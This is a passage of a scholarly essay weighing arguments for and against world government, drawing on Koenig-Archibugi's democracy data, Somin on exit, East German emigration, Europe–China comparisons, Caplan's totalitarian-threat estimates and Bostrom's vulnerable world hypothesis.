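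The American example is also less reassuring than Deudney needs it to be. The arrangement that protected the states from the central government also protected slaveholders, and it ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Is global democracy possible?*, cites research finding that, even after the war, the weak federal presence in the South allowed local governments to violate citizens' rights. A world federation built on mutual restraint might likewise do little for people whose own governments oppress them.

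Yunker would loosen the union further, into a federation whose members could secede freely and keep their own armed forces, because he thinks an all-powerful world government would carry an unacceptable risk of totalitarian tyranny. This would meet much of Ilya Somin's objection about exit, at least for whole countries. But the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drafted a plan for a world authority in 1958, had argued that if states kept even a tenth of their weapons, no world police force could be sure of stopping an aggressor. A federation that a nuclear-armed member can leave at will cannot guarantee peace. It would hardly be a world government, since it could not enforce its decisions against the members most likely to defy them. Making the design safer for liberty therefore makes it less able to prevent the wars that were supposed to justify it.

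### Tännsjö's case for global democracy

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö doubts that such compromises can work. In *Global Democracy* (2008) he argues that war, global injustice and environmental damage all call for a world government, because sovereign states can refuse to do their share. He rejects arrangements in which global institutions share power with sovereign states, since in a serious conflict one or the other must have final authority. He would give that authority to a parliament elected by the people of the world.

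He later accepted a much riskier route to world government. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he argued that the climate crisis may not leave enough time to create one democratically, so a global despotism might have to come first and democracy afterwards.

This plan depends on despots giving up power, and the record is mixed. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate the world's political systems. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that autocracies which begin to democratise succeed about 70 percent of the time. But only 18 countries were democratising in 2025, and the 70 percent figure excludes autocracies that never begin. All these countries also had democracies elsewhere to learn from, trade with or borrow from, which a global despotism would not have.

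### Size, wealth and homogeneity

Robert Dahl, a leading scholar of democracy, thought that even a well-meaning world government could not be democratic. He argued that as a political unit grows, each citizen has less chance to take part in its decisions, and that in a world government each would have almost no chance. But in 1973 he and Edward Tufte had written that a reasonable democrat might accept less influence over a government that could achieve more. A voter in a small country has more influence over its climate policy than she would have over a world government's, but her country's policy has almost no effect on the climate.

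Other sceptics say that the world is too poor, too unequal or too divided for democracy. Koenig-Archibugi tested these claims against the record of existing countries. He counted global democracy as possible unless it would violate a condition that research had shown to be *necessary* for democracy. This test is easy to pass, because a single lasting democracy without a supposed condition shows that the condition isn't necessary.

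| Supposed condition | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural homogeneity | 166 countries | Ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions have no significant effect on democracy |
| Wealth | Countries from 1950 to 1990 | Income does not affect whether democracy begins, but richer democracies last longer |
| Economic equality | The most unequal democracies around 2000 | Brazil, South Africa and Chile scored 57 to 59 on the Gini index of inequality; the whole world scored 64 |
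| Small size | More than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000 | Larger countries do somewhat better on most measures of democracy |

The finding on size comes from the economist Andrew Rose, who controlled for 27 other factors. It is weaker than it looks, because one of his four measures gave the opposite result, though not a statistically significant one, and earlier studies had mixed results on whether size helps or hurts democracy. On this evidence, large countries are not clearly worse at democracy than small ones.

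The finding on wealth is less encouraging for a world government, because the question is whether it would stay democratic. Koenig-Archibugi accepts that continuing poverty would endanger a global democracy once it existed. The only necessary condition he found was a degree of central authority, more than the world has now but less than a complete monopoly of force.

Someone could object that a country can be democratic without one of these advantages but not without all of them. Koenig-Archibugi answered this objection in 2011 with the example of India, which had nearly 1.2 billion people, 114 languages in its census, widespread poverty and a caste system, yet had been a democracy for most of the time since independence. Nord and colleagues now class India as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds elections but they are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. India still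 shows that democracy can begin and survive for decades in such conditions, but it is no longer good evidence that democracy will endure in them.

### A simulated world state

In the 2024 book, Koenig-Archibugi moved from what is possible to what is likely to last. He collected data on most of the world's countries over 120 years, including their geography, economies and cultures, and used a machine-learning method called lasso to find which features best predict how long a democracy survives. Lasso gives each feature a weight *w* and chooses the weights that minimise

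prediction error + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₖ|)

where λ is a penalty on large weights. A feature that adds little to the prediction ends up with a weight of zero and drops out of the formula. He then entered the figures for the whole world, as if it were one country, and calculated how long its democracy would be expected to last.

Koenig-Archibugi (2025) summarises the result in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*: a world government that began as a democracy would have a "rather high" chance of remaining one, about the same as the average for countries that have been democratic at some time since 1900. Rawls and Waltz offered nothing comparable. Anyone who still thinks that diversity or inequality would doom a world democracy should explain why they have not doomed more national democracies.

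The result is weaker evidence about a world state, which would be larger than any country in the data, because no statistical method can show that a pattern continues beyond the largest case. The world has nearly six times as many people as India. If proportional differences in size are what matter, extrapolating that far is not absurd, since India has about four times as many people as the United States.

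A bigger difficulty is that every democracy in the data had other countries around it. A feature that all cases share cannot improve the prediction, so Lasso gives it a weight of zero whether or not it matters. The simulation therefore treats the loss of an outside world as harmless, although premise 3 is about that loss. More data on existing countries would not solve this, because they all have other countries around them too.

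Being as durable as the average national democracy would also be less reassuring for a world democracy, because no foreign democracy would exist to help restore it if it failed. Germany's first democracy lasted 14 years, and West Germany's began under occupation by foreign democracies.

### The base rate and conditional membership

The world government in the simulation starts out democratic, but most of its citizens would not come from democracies. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They estimate that 74 percent of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Only 7 percent live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures, as well as elections, effectively restrain the government.

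Nord and colleagues say that 13 of the countries classified as democracies might be autocracies, and 8 of those classified as autocracies might be democracies. India, which they do not treat as a borderline case, affects the share of people living in autocracies more than all the small countries together. If India counted as a democracy, that share would fall to about 56 percent, still a majority.

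Under the Chicago draft of 1948, with one delegate per million people, about 6,000 of some 8,200 delegates would now come from autocracies. The rulers of those countries could decide who stood for election and what voters heard, so the delegate count would not show that the voters prefer autocracy. Koenig-Archibugi cites Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli's survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, in which majorities in every country except the United States supported a democratic world government. However, people who support the idea in a survey may change their minds during a real campaign, and those in autocracies may never get to vote on it freely.

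The trend also raises doubts about constitutional safeguards. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. By their measure, Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in one year, although elections were largely unaffected. This happened in a rich federation with an old constitution, the kind of system that Madison helped to design and Deudney takes as a model.

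Federalists can reply that a world federation need not admit autocracies. Koenig-Archibugi's universal republic would be open to every population that wants to join and chooses its representatives in free and fair elections. It could begin with a critical mass of states and grow. According to Democracy Without Borders' review of the book, he thinks such a group would probably succeed if it tried, since states have already transferred a good deal of legal authority to international organisations. He rules out forcing anyone to join, because nine states have nuclear weapons.

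Conditional membership largely removes the worry that autocrats would control the federation from the start. It would also leave rivals and places of refuge outside, so premise 3 would not yet apply. But by V-Dem's count, the federation could now include only about a quarter of humanity. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) would be ineligible, and without them the federation could not prevent a nuclear war. It might still deter attacks on its members, as NATO does, but it could not claim that preventing nuclear war justified its powers over them.

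States can also stop being democratic after they join. The European Union admits only democracies, yet Nord and colleagues class Hungary, a member since 2004, as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and they find democracy declining in seven member states. The Union can suspend a member's votes but has no procedure for expelling it. If a world federation expelled such members, it would create armed and resentful neighbours, and if it kept them, autocrats would help to choose its government. Admitting only democracies also wouldn't protect anyone if the federal government itself began to rig elections, because that government would decide which members' elections were fair.

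## The evidence on exit, rivalry between states and repression

If a world federation began to rig its elections, its citizens could not move to a freer country or ask one for help. This is central to Ilya Somin's case against world government. The evidence has to come from separate states, whose people can sometimes leave and whose rulers usually have rivals.

### Somin's three dangers

In an August 2017 essay, which he later revised for the Cato Institute, Somin lists three dangers, starting with the most likely and least serious.

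According to Somin, the most likely danger is that a world government would stifle diversity and competition. Any policy for the whole world would badly hurt some groups, and he sees no point in a world government that let every region decide for itself. States now compete for investment and skilled workers, which discourages high taxes and rewards successful reforms. They also learn from one another, and Somin thinks the example of Spain and Portugal probably encouraged the Latin American countries that became democracies in the 1980s.

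Like Mill's argument about experiments, this one is much weaker against a federation with few powers. In the Cato Institute version, Somin adds the example of a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational firms. 140 governments had endorsed the tax, but he expected it to fail unless some powerful body imposed it. The European Union, Britain and Japan have since begun to apply such a tax by agreement. States can therefore limit competition among themselves without a world government, though a world government could force every country to take part.

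Another danger is the end of foot voting, which means choosing a government by moving. A single voter almost never changes the result of an election, but a person who emigrates changes which government she lives under. She also has more reason than a voter to learn about her options.

Somin does not trust elections to replace exit because he thinks voters know too little. One vote so rarely matters, he argues, that most people sensibly spend little time on politics, and modern governments do too much for anyone to follow. He thinks a world government would make this worse, since voters would have to judge policies for places they know little about, and he asks how well Americans would understand the problems of the Chinese. This objection is weaker if the government has few powers. Voters could follow a federation that controlled only nuclear weapons more easily than they follow their own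 national governments.

Despotism is the least likely danger and the worst. Demagogues can exploit ignorant voters, and Somin, following the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that a global dictatorship would have no free rivals to undermine it. In the revised essay, he adds that nuclear-armed states now deter one another, whereas a world government with the only nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fear of retaliation. Somin thinks fear of foreign intervention partly restrains dictators from using such weapons at home. But that restraint is unreliable, because his own examples, Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad, used weapons of mass destruction against internal opponents even though rival states existed.

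Unlike many opponents of world government, who want to protect the nation, Somin calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world and favours a strong presumption for open borders. His support for free movement also leads him to reject a world state, because he thinks the freedom to move is worth little if the same government rules everywhere. He would like many governments with open borders between them, but most people today cannot settle in the country of their choice. A federation that guaranteed free movement might give them more choice over the policies its members still set, but they could not escape the centre's policies by moving within it.

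### Rescue and restraint

Exit can rescue the person who leaves and restrain the ruler. These two effects need separate evidence, because emigrants may find safety without improving the government they leave behind.

Exit can rescue anyone who has a way out and a country that will let them in. It restrains a ruler only if the ruler loses something when people leave and finds it easier to treat them better than to stop them. A ruler who can build a wall has less reason to make concessions, and one who is glad to be rid of opponents has none. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that exit can even help a bad government, because the people most likely to protest are often the first to leave.

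### The flight from East Germany

East Germany, the communist state founded in 1949, shows both mechanisms. It fortified its border with West Germany in the early 1950s, but its people could still take public transport from East Berlin to West Berlin. About 2.7 million people went west before August 1961, according to *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)* in German History in Documents and Images. They had the unusual advantage that West Germany regarded them as its own citizens, which made entry simple, according to Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Flight & Division*.

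In 1952 the East German government began pushing farmers into cooperatives and squeezing private businesses. Three Soviet officials reported the consequences to Moscow in *Memorandum from General Vasilii Chuikov, Pavel Yudin, and Ivan Il'ichev* (1953). About 166,000 people had left the country in 1952, and more than 120,000 in the first four months of 1953. The number of farmers leaving illegally rose from 1,250 in all of 1951 to 7,555 in those four months. Arrests also rose, from 11,346 in the first half of 1952 to 14,348 in the first quarter of 1953. So the open route through Berlin did not at first stop repression from getting worse.

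The losses eventually changed policy. To end the departures, Chuikov and colleagues proposed lower delivery quotas for farmers and an amnesty for 15,000 to 17,000 prisoners. On 2 June the Soviet government issued *On Measures to Improve the Health of the Political Situation* (USSR Council of Ministers 1953), which called the mass flight the clearest sign of discontent. The government told the East German leaders to halt forced collectivisation, review the cases of people convicted on weak grounds and stop persecuting a church youth group. A week later, in *From a Communiqué by the Politburo of the Central Committee* (SED Politburo 1953), the ruling party admitted serious mistakes and said many people had left because of them.

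Rulers seldom give emigration as their reason for easing repression, so these documents are strong evidence that exit can restrain them. They don't show that emigration was the only cause, since Stalin had died in March and his successors were also softening policy in Hungary. The restraint didn't last. East German workers revolted on 17 June, and the Soviet military suppressed them, according to German History in Documents and Images. The government later resumed collectivisation and completed it in 1960, when about 200,000 people left.

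The government also made leaving more dangerous. It introduced severe penalties for "flight from the republic" in 1957, according to Country Studies, and on 13 August 1961 it began to build the Berlin Wall. The yearly figures in *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* show how well this worked:

| | Before the Wall, 1949 to August 1961 | After the Wall, 1962 to 1988 |
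|---|---|---|
| People who left | About 2.7 million | About 564,000 |
| Average per year | About 220,000 | About 21,000 |

About two-thirds of the people who left East Germany after the Berlin Wall was built had permission, and in the early years most of them were of retirement age. The government thus let out people it could easily do without and kept the young workers it needed. Escapes through the border fortifications fell from 5,761 in 1962 to 160 in 1985.

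Conscription may be the clearest example of a policy that the threat of exit had prevented in East Germany. West Germany introduced conscription in 1956, but East Germany relied on volunteers until January 1962, five months after the Wall closed the route through Berlin. Country Studies' *The Warsaw Pact and the National People's Army* attributes the change to growing difficulty in finding recruits. Before the Wall, a young man could have avoided the draft by taking a train to West Berlin, and nearly half of those who fled were under 25.

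Other countries continued to help East Germans after 1961. West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, usually with goods. From May 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary to Austria while growing crowds at home demanded democracy and the right to travel, and the Wall fell that November. Hirschman later concluded that exit and protest had reinforced each other that year, after decades in which exit had weakened protest. A world government could have kept the Hungarian border shut. But foreign governments can also prolong a tyranny. The Soviet Union had set up the East German dictatorship and rescued it in 1953, and the regime collapsed soon after Moscow was no longer willing to send in troops.

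### Divided Europe and unified China

Historians have tested Montesquieu's idea that Europe owed its liberty to its division by comparing Europe with China over two thousand years. Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, observes in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, while no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. China repeatedly reunited after it broke up. Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division was the most important precondition for modern economic growth.

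His explanation relies on competition and exit. He told Stanford News, in *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019), that empires brought peace but "tended to stifle experimentation and dissent". A review from the Cato Institute quotes his claim that Europe's rival states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital". John Locke, for instance, fled from England to the Dutch Republic in 1683. The economic historian Mark Koyama similarly argues in his review of the book, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), that Europe's conservatives could not coordinate the suppression of new ideas, whereas China's Qing dynasty persecuted writers across a whole empire.

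*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) offers a model of why one region was unified and the other divided. In it, armies grow weaker with distance from the capital, and a ruler who leaves too much territory unprotected faces a revolt. China's main threat came from the nomads to its north, so a single empire could put its capital near that frontier and avoid paying for rival armies. Europe faced invaders from several directions, and several states could resist them more cheaply than one.

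They tested the Chinese half of this theory with decade-by-decade records. Each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher long-run probability of unification. Unified empires might have attracted attacks rather than formed in response to them, so they also used droughts and floods, which drove nomads to raid, to isolate the effect of the attacks. This gave a larger estimate, about 20 points, but they warn that bad weather could have affected unity in other ways.

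Their figures, with Koyama's for armies, also show what division cost:

| Measure | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political unity | 37 states in the year 600, 114 in 1300 | One authority for 1,008 of the years from 0 to 1800 |
| Tax per person in 1750 | 58 grams of silver | 12 grams of silver |
| Wars before 1750 that killed over 5 million people | 2 | 5 |
| Soldiers as a share of the population | Prussia 4% (1750), Sweden 8.5% (1707) | 0.5% (1700) |

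The tax figures count against Somin's claim that competition between states restrains taxation. Europe's rulers had to pay for wars against one another, and their subjects paid nearly five times as much silver per person in tax as the Chinese did. Somin could reply that he means competition for mobile firms and workers, which was much weaker when most people were peasants. Heavy taxation also isn't a good measure of repression, since the Dutch Republic had the highest taxes in the comparison and was one of the freest countries in Europe.

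The war figures are evidence in favour of division. Europe had wars more often, but China's were more destructive because a whole empire could collapse at once. Ko and colleagues cite an estimate that China lost about a third of its population between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions. Estimates of deaths in wars that long ago are very rough, but they suggest that disasters spread less easily across a divided continent.

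None of this research measures repression directly. Scheidel explains growth and power, and Ko and colleagues explain unification, taxes and swings in population. Even if someone built a good index of liberty for the whole period, the two regions differ in too many other ways for division to take all the credit:

- Europe's mountains and coastlines may have shaped its economy as well as its borders.
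- The Catholic Church limited the power of kings and weakened clans, which some scholars think made parliaments possible.
- European scholars shared a culture across borders, so a book that one ruler banned could find readers elsewhere.
- China's examination system trained generations of officials to serve the central state.

Scheidel argues that the Church became so powerful only because no emperor controlled it. That would make the Church's power part of how division contributed to freedom rather than a separate cause. But Europe was divided for a thousand years before most of its people had much freedom, so division alone was not enough. Koyama, who finds the thesis fairly persuasive, says nobody yet knows "how much it mattered". He also notes that India and the Middle East have been studied much less.

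Some of the benefit may have come from weak government at home. European kings who could not raise taxes by themselves had to bargain with nobles, cities and parliaments, and the member states of a world federation could check its power in a similar way. The comparison is also a limited guide to world government because every region in the study had neighbours, including unified China, whose emperors feared the nomads.

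### Repression in a world of rivals

Rivalry can make governments more oppressive. Prussia and Sweden kept so many men under arms that historians call them garrison states. Governments on both sides of the two world wars conscripted tens of millions of people, censored the press and imprisoned objectors. Scheidel also attributes Europe's overseas expansion to competition between its states. If he is right, the rivalry that gave European dissidents somewhere to flee also helped bring much of Africa, Asia and the Americas under foreign rule.

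Some of the most repressive states are small and have powerful enemies next door. North Korea has about 26 million people and faces a richer, freer rival across a fortified border. Its government uses that rivalry to justify long conscription and constant surveillance. China sends back many of those who escape across the northern border. Eritrea, which has only a few million people, made national service indefinite after its war with Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000, and hundreds of thousands of Eritreans have since fled. The government taxes citizens abroad at 2 percent of their income, so it can profit from their departure.

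These cases show that rival states don't reliably moderate a ruler in the way Kant had hoped. But rivals still give people somewhere to flee, and about 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea. They also limit how many people each government can oppress. A world government as bad as North Korea's would oppress everyone and leave them nowhere to flee.

Exit also fails when other countries refuse entry. In the late 1930s the Nazi government wanted Jews to leave Germany, but most countries admitted few of them. The liner *St. Louis* sailed from Hamburg in May 1939 with 937 passengers, almost all Jewish refugees. Cuba let in only 28, the United States refused the rest, and the ship returned to Europe, where more than 250 of them later died in the Holocaust. The world had about sixty sovereign states, but this gave such refugees little protection because each state could close its border.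 A world government that guaranteed free movement might have saved them, but one under Nazi control would have left even the passengers who found safety without a refuge.

### Central power against local repression

The American South offers a test of exit without border controls. Southern states enforced racial segregation by law, but Black Americans were free to move north, and about six million did between 1910 and 1970. Many escaped the worst of the repression. Southern landowners lost cheap labour, and some offered better wages or schools to keep workers, but the departures did not lead any state in the Deep South to dismantle segregation.

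The federal government ended Jim Crow. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and three years later President Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black pupils could attend a white school. Congress banned segregation in public places in 1964 and protected the right to vote in 1965. In Mississippi the share of eligible Black people registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent in two years. Exit contributed indirectly, because Black migrants from the South could vote in Northern states, where politicians wanted their support.

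This is the best historical argument against treating central power only as a threat. A government with authority over local rulers can protect people who cannot leave, and a world government might do the same for the subjects of today's dictators. But the argument depends on who controls the central government. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, the same federal government forced free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Thousands went on to Canada, where American law did not apply and they had the kind of refuge that Gibbon's exiles had lacked.

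Foreign rivalry also influenced the federal government's conduct. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping communist propaganda abroad. A world government would have no rival to embarrass it in this way, although its own citizens still could if they were free to speak.

### How far this supports premise 3

There is strong evidence for the first half of premise 3, that a world government's errors would be harder to escape. Millions of East Germans and thousands of fugitive slaves reached safety because another government ruled the place they fled to. People whom no country will admit today would lose the least. People would also lose less under a federation whose members could refuse to hand them over, but the American case shows that a central government may take that right away.

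The second half, that its errors would be harder to reverse, has weaker support. Foreign armies and examples have helped to remove some dictatorships, but they have kept others in power, and people have also overthrown rulers with little outside help. A dictator's fall can also depend on having somewhere to flee. Ferdinand Marcos left the Philippines for Hawaii in 1986, and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali left Tunisia for Saudi Arabia in 2011. A world dictator would have no such refuge, and so would have more reason to fight to the end.

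## Permanent tyranny against human extinction, 2002 to 2026

A world dictator who survived every revolt might make tyranny permanent. In 2002 Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently cripple its future. His examples included nuclear war, engineered diseases, and a stable, repressive world government. Anyone who proposes a world government to prevent human extinction therefore has to compare the danger it would reduce with the danger it would create.

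### How totalitarian regimes ended

By the estimates in Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the governments of the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mao's China killed about 110 million civilians between them. None of these governments kept up its worst violence for forty years. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Somin follows on global dictatorship, asks whether such regimes always end quickly or whether the world was lucky. If they always end quickly, a totalitarian world government would be terrible but temporary. Caplan thinks the world was lucky, and argues as follows:

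1. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and could probably have ruled for life if he had attacked fewer countries.
2. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Their power was secure even while their policies starved millions of people, so misery alone does not bring such a regime down.
3. Their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work for themselves, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union collapsed.
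4. The successors lost faith largely because free countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials had the best view of them.
5. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with other countries, as communist Albania did. But it then learns nothing from them and falls behind, until they can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.
6. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and its economy and science could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

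This gives premise 3 a specific mechanism, in which free countries weaken a tyranny by changing the minds of its future rulers. But the successors may have had other motives. Stalin's heirs had feared that he would have them shot, and Mao had purged Deng twice, so they would have had selfish reasons to end the terror even if no free country had existed. The inner circle of a world government would have the same reasons. However, rulers who only want to protect themselves can end the terror without reforming any further. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have lasted well, so a totalitarian world government might soften within a generation and still leave its subjects no way to remove it.

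Another doubt is that lasting totalitarianism may not require a world government, in which case creating one would add less to the danger than Caplan believes. North Korea's ruling family has held power for nearly eighty years, even though neighbouring South Korea is richer. Kim Jong Un saw a free country at first hand when he went to school in Switzerland, but he did not liberalise after inheriting power in 2011.

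A world government would also have no foreign enemies, which have helped tyrants in the past. Caplan borrows from George Orwell's novel *1984* the idea that such enemies keep up a regime's ideological fervour, which supports Deudney's point about rulers who use them to justify repression.

Caplan thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong a tyranny, because the Soviet government after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technologies that would stop a secret sceptic from coming to power. Brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics out of the ruling party, longer lifespans for leaders could delay the succession, and AI might remove the need for a successor.

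### Five percent over a thousand years

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also said how the estimate would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
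| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Very little supports these figures. Caplan did not derive them from a data set or model, and he called them guesswork. He had only a handful of regimes to reason from, and he counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He gave numbers because they show what a person believes more clearly than a word like "serious" does.

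Caplan's figures imply about a 20 percent chance of political unification within a thousand years, though he didn't state this. He gave a totalitarian world government a 5 percent chance overall and a 25 percent chance if the number of countries falls to one, which must happen for such a government to exist. A 20 percent chance is quite high for something that has never happened. He thought the European Union might inspire imitators that would gradually merge.

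Much of the 250-fold gap between 0.1 and 25 percent is true by definition, since a world government can hardly exist while the number of countries stays the same. The gap is therefore weaker evidence against world government than it looks. A useful comparison would be between a planned, democratic world government and a serious attempt to avoid one. Bostrom raised this point in correspondence with Caplan, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one, because a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might otherwise subdue the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the others.

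Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might become the excuse for a world government and so lead to a worse disaster. But he also wrote that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". He therefore accepted that the case against world government could be rebutted. In a later post on Econlib, he repeated his 5 percent estimate and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

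### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) describes conditions under which humanity might be doomed without decisive action. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than care.

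His main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his version, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Secrecy would eventually fail, because other physicists would have the same idea. Governments might then ban glass and search people's homes, but people with grudges would still destroy many cities.

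The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
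- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity would probably recover from a disaster of that size, so evidence for the hypothesis is not necessarily evidence of a high risk of extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

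He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Extremely effective policing everywhere |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | An authority able to restrain states |
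| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | An authority able to make every state do its part |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Einstein and Baruch were worried about type 2a. A world federation that controlled only the weapons of states might deal with it while leaving most private life alone. Type 1 threatens individual liberty more because the danger could come from anyone.

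Bostrom considers less drastic remedies for type 1 and finds them inadequate. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though governments could discourage particular lines of research. He thinks halving the number of would-be mass murderers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a single killer might be enough.

### Surveillance of everyone

Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" for type 1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. If AI software detects suspicious movements or objects, it passes the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate images and monitors the officers too. He calculates that it would cost about $140 a person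 each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

The names are ironic, and Bostrom acknowledges the dangers. Universal surveillance could help a despot prevent rebellion, or help an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. If a pernicious ideology took over a world authority, it might mean "game over for political progress", because the authority might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system kept on standby would be dangerous, and he calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". But he points out that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build the system from nothing. A carefully designed system that could be used only with the approval of several independent bodies might also be safer than one that frightened governments built in a hurry.

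Surveillance does not by itself require a world government, since each state could watch its own people, but some might refuse. If one person anywhere could release a disease that killed billions, a country that protected privacy would endanger everyone else, and Bostrom says that other states would have grounds for complaint. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on people being able to leave a repressive state, because other states would want to coerce any country that offered refuge from surveillance.

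Bostrom calls the solution "global governance", but a body able to impose its will on any state would be a world government, even if it dealt only with mass destruction. He also says that the dominance of one superpower would in theory be enough. A vulnerable world would thus need something close to a singleton, with very great power over a short list of dangers. Bostrom doesn't try to answer the old constitutional question of whether anyone could confine so much power to a short list.

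He also does not recommend the Panopticon or a world government. He writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he largely leaves aside the reasons against them. Critics such as the investor Peter Thiel overlook this when they treat the paper as a programme for tyranny. In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

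### Huemer's argument against his own view

Michael Huemer, who uses the story of the vigilante to condemn most of what governments do, published an argument against his own libertarian position two years later. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) admits that he chose the title to attract readers. He thinks there might be a good argument for a very intrusive state, though he does not defend concentration camps or bans on criticising the government.

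He began with the number of people who might live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years with an average population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, the number of future lives is

8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion.

A decision that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction then carries an expected loss of 100 million lives. Huemer observed that most people would laugh at anyone who worried about such a small risk.

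Huemer then argued that technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper, and that people can nearly always use it to do harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity easily, and among 8 billion people, somebody will want to. He considered restricting particular technologies or building defences, but feared that nobody could foresee every threat. He concluded that people might have to accept constant monitoring of everyone, including officials, and asked his readers for a better idea.

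Huemer's figure of 100 million depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as people alive now. In a post on Econlib, Caplan considers the same one-in-a-million risk but counts only the seven billion people then living, so the expected loss is 7,000 lives. Huemer's figure is about 14,000 times larger. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive, or who thinks that failing to create people harms nobody, will find Huemer's argument much weaker.

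A second difficulty, even for those who accept the figure, is that the intrusive state might itself increase the risk of extinction, and each one-in-a-million increase would also count as 100 million lives lost. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes often miss disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such regimes can be effective against a danger they take seriously, and Stalin got his atomic bomb very quickly. Nobody can estimate a tyranny's effect on the risk of extinction to within one in a million, so Huemer's calculation can justify one only if the reduction in risk is large enough to estimate.

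One reader replied that states have always been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer accepted this but thought individuals would be far more dangerous if they had the same power. He was nearly certain that humanity would die out within a year if anyone could destroy it, and that it would last vastly longer if only the largest governments could. He reasoned that almost any large group, deciding together, would choose to survive. This is a good defence of accountable government but not of tyranny, where one person may decide. Huemer himself complained that the American president can legally order a nuclear first strike alone.

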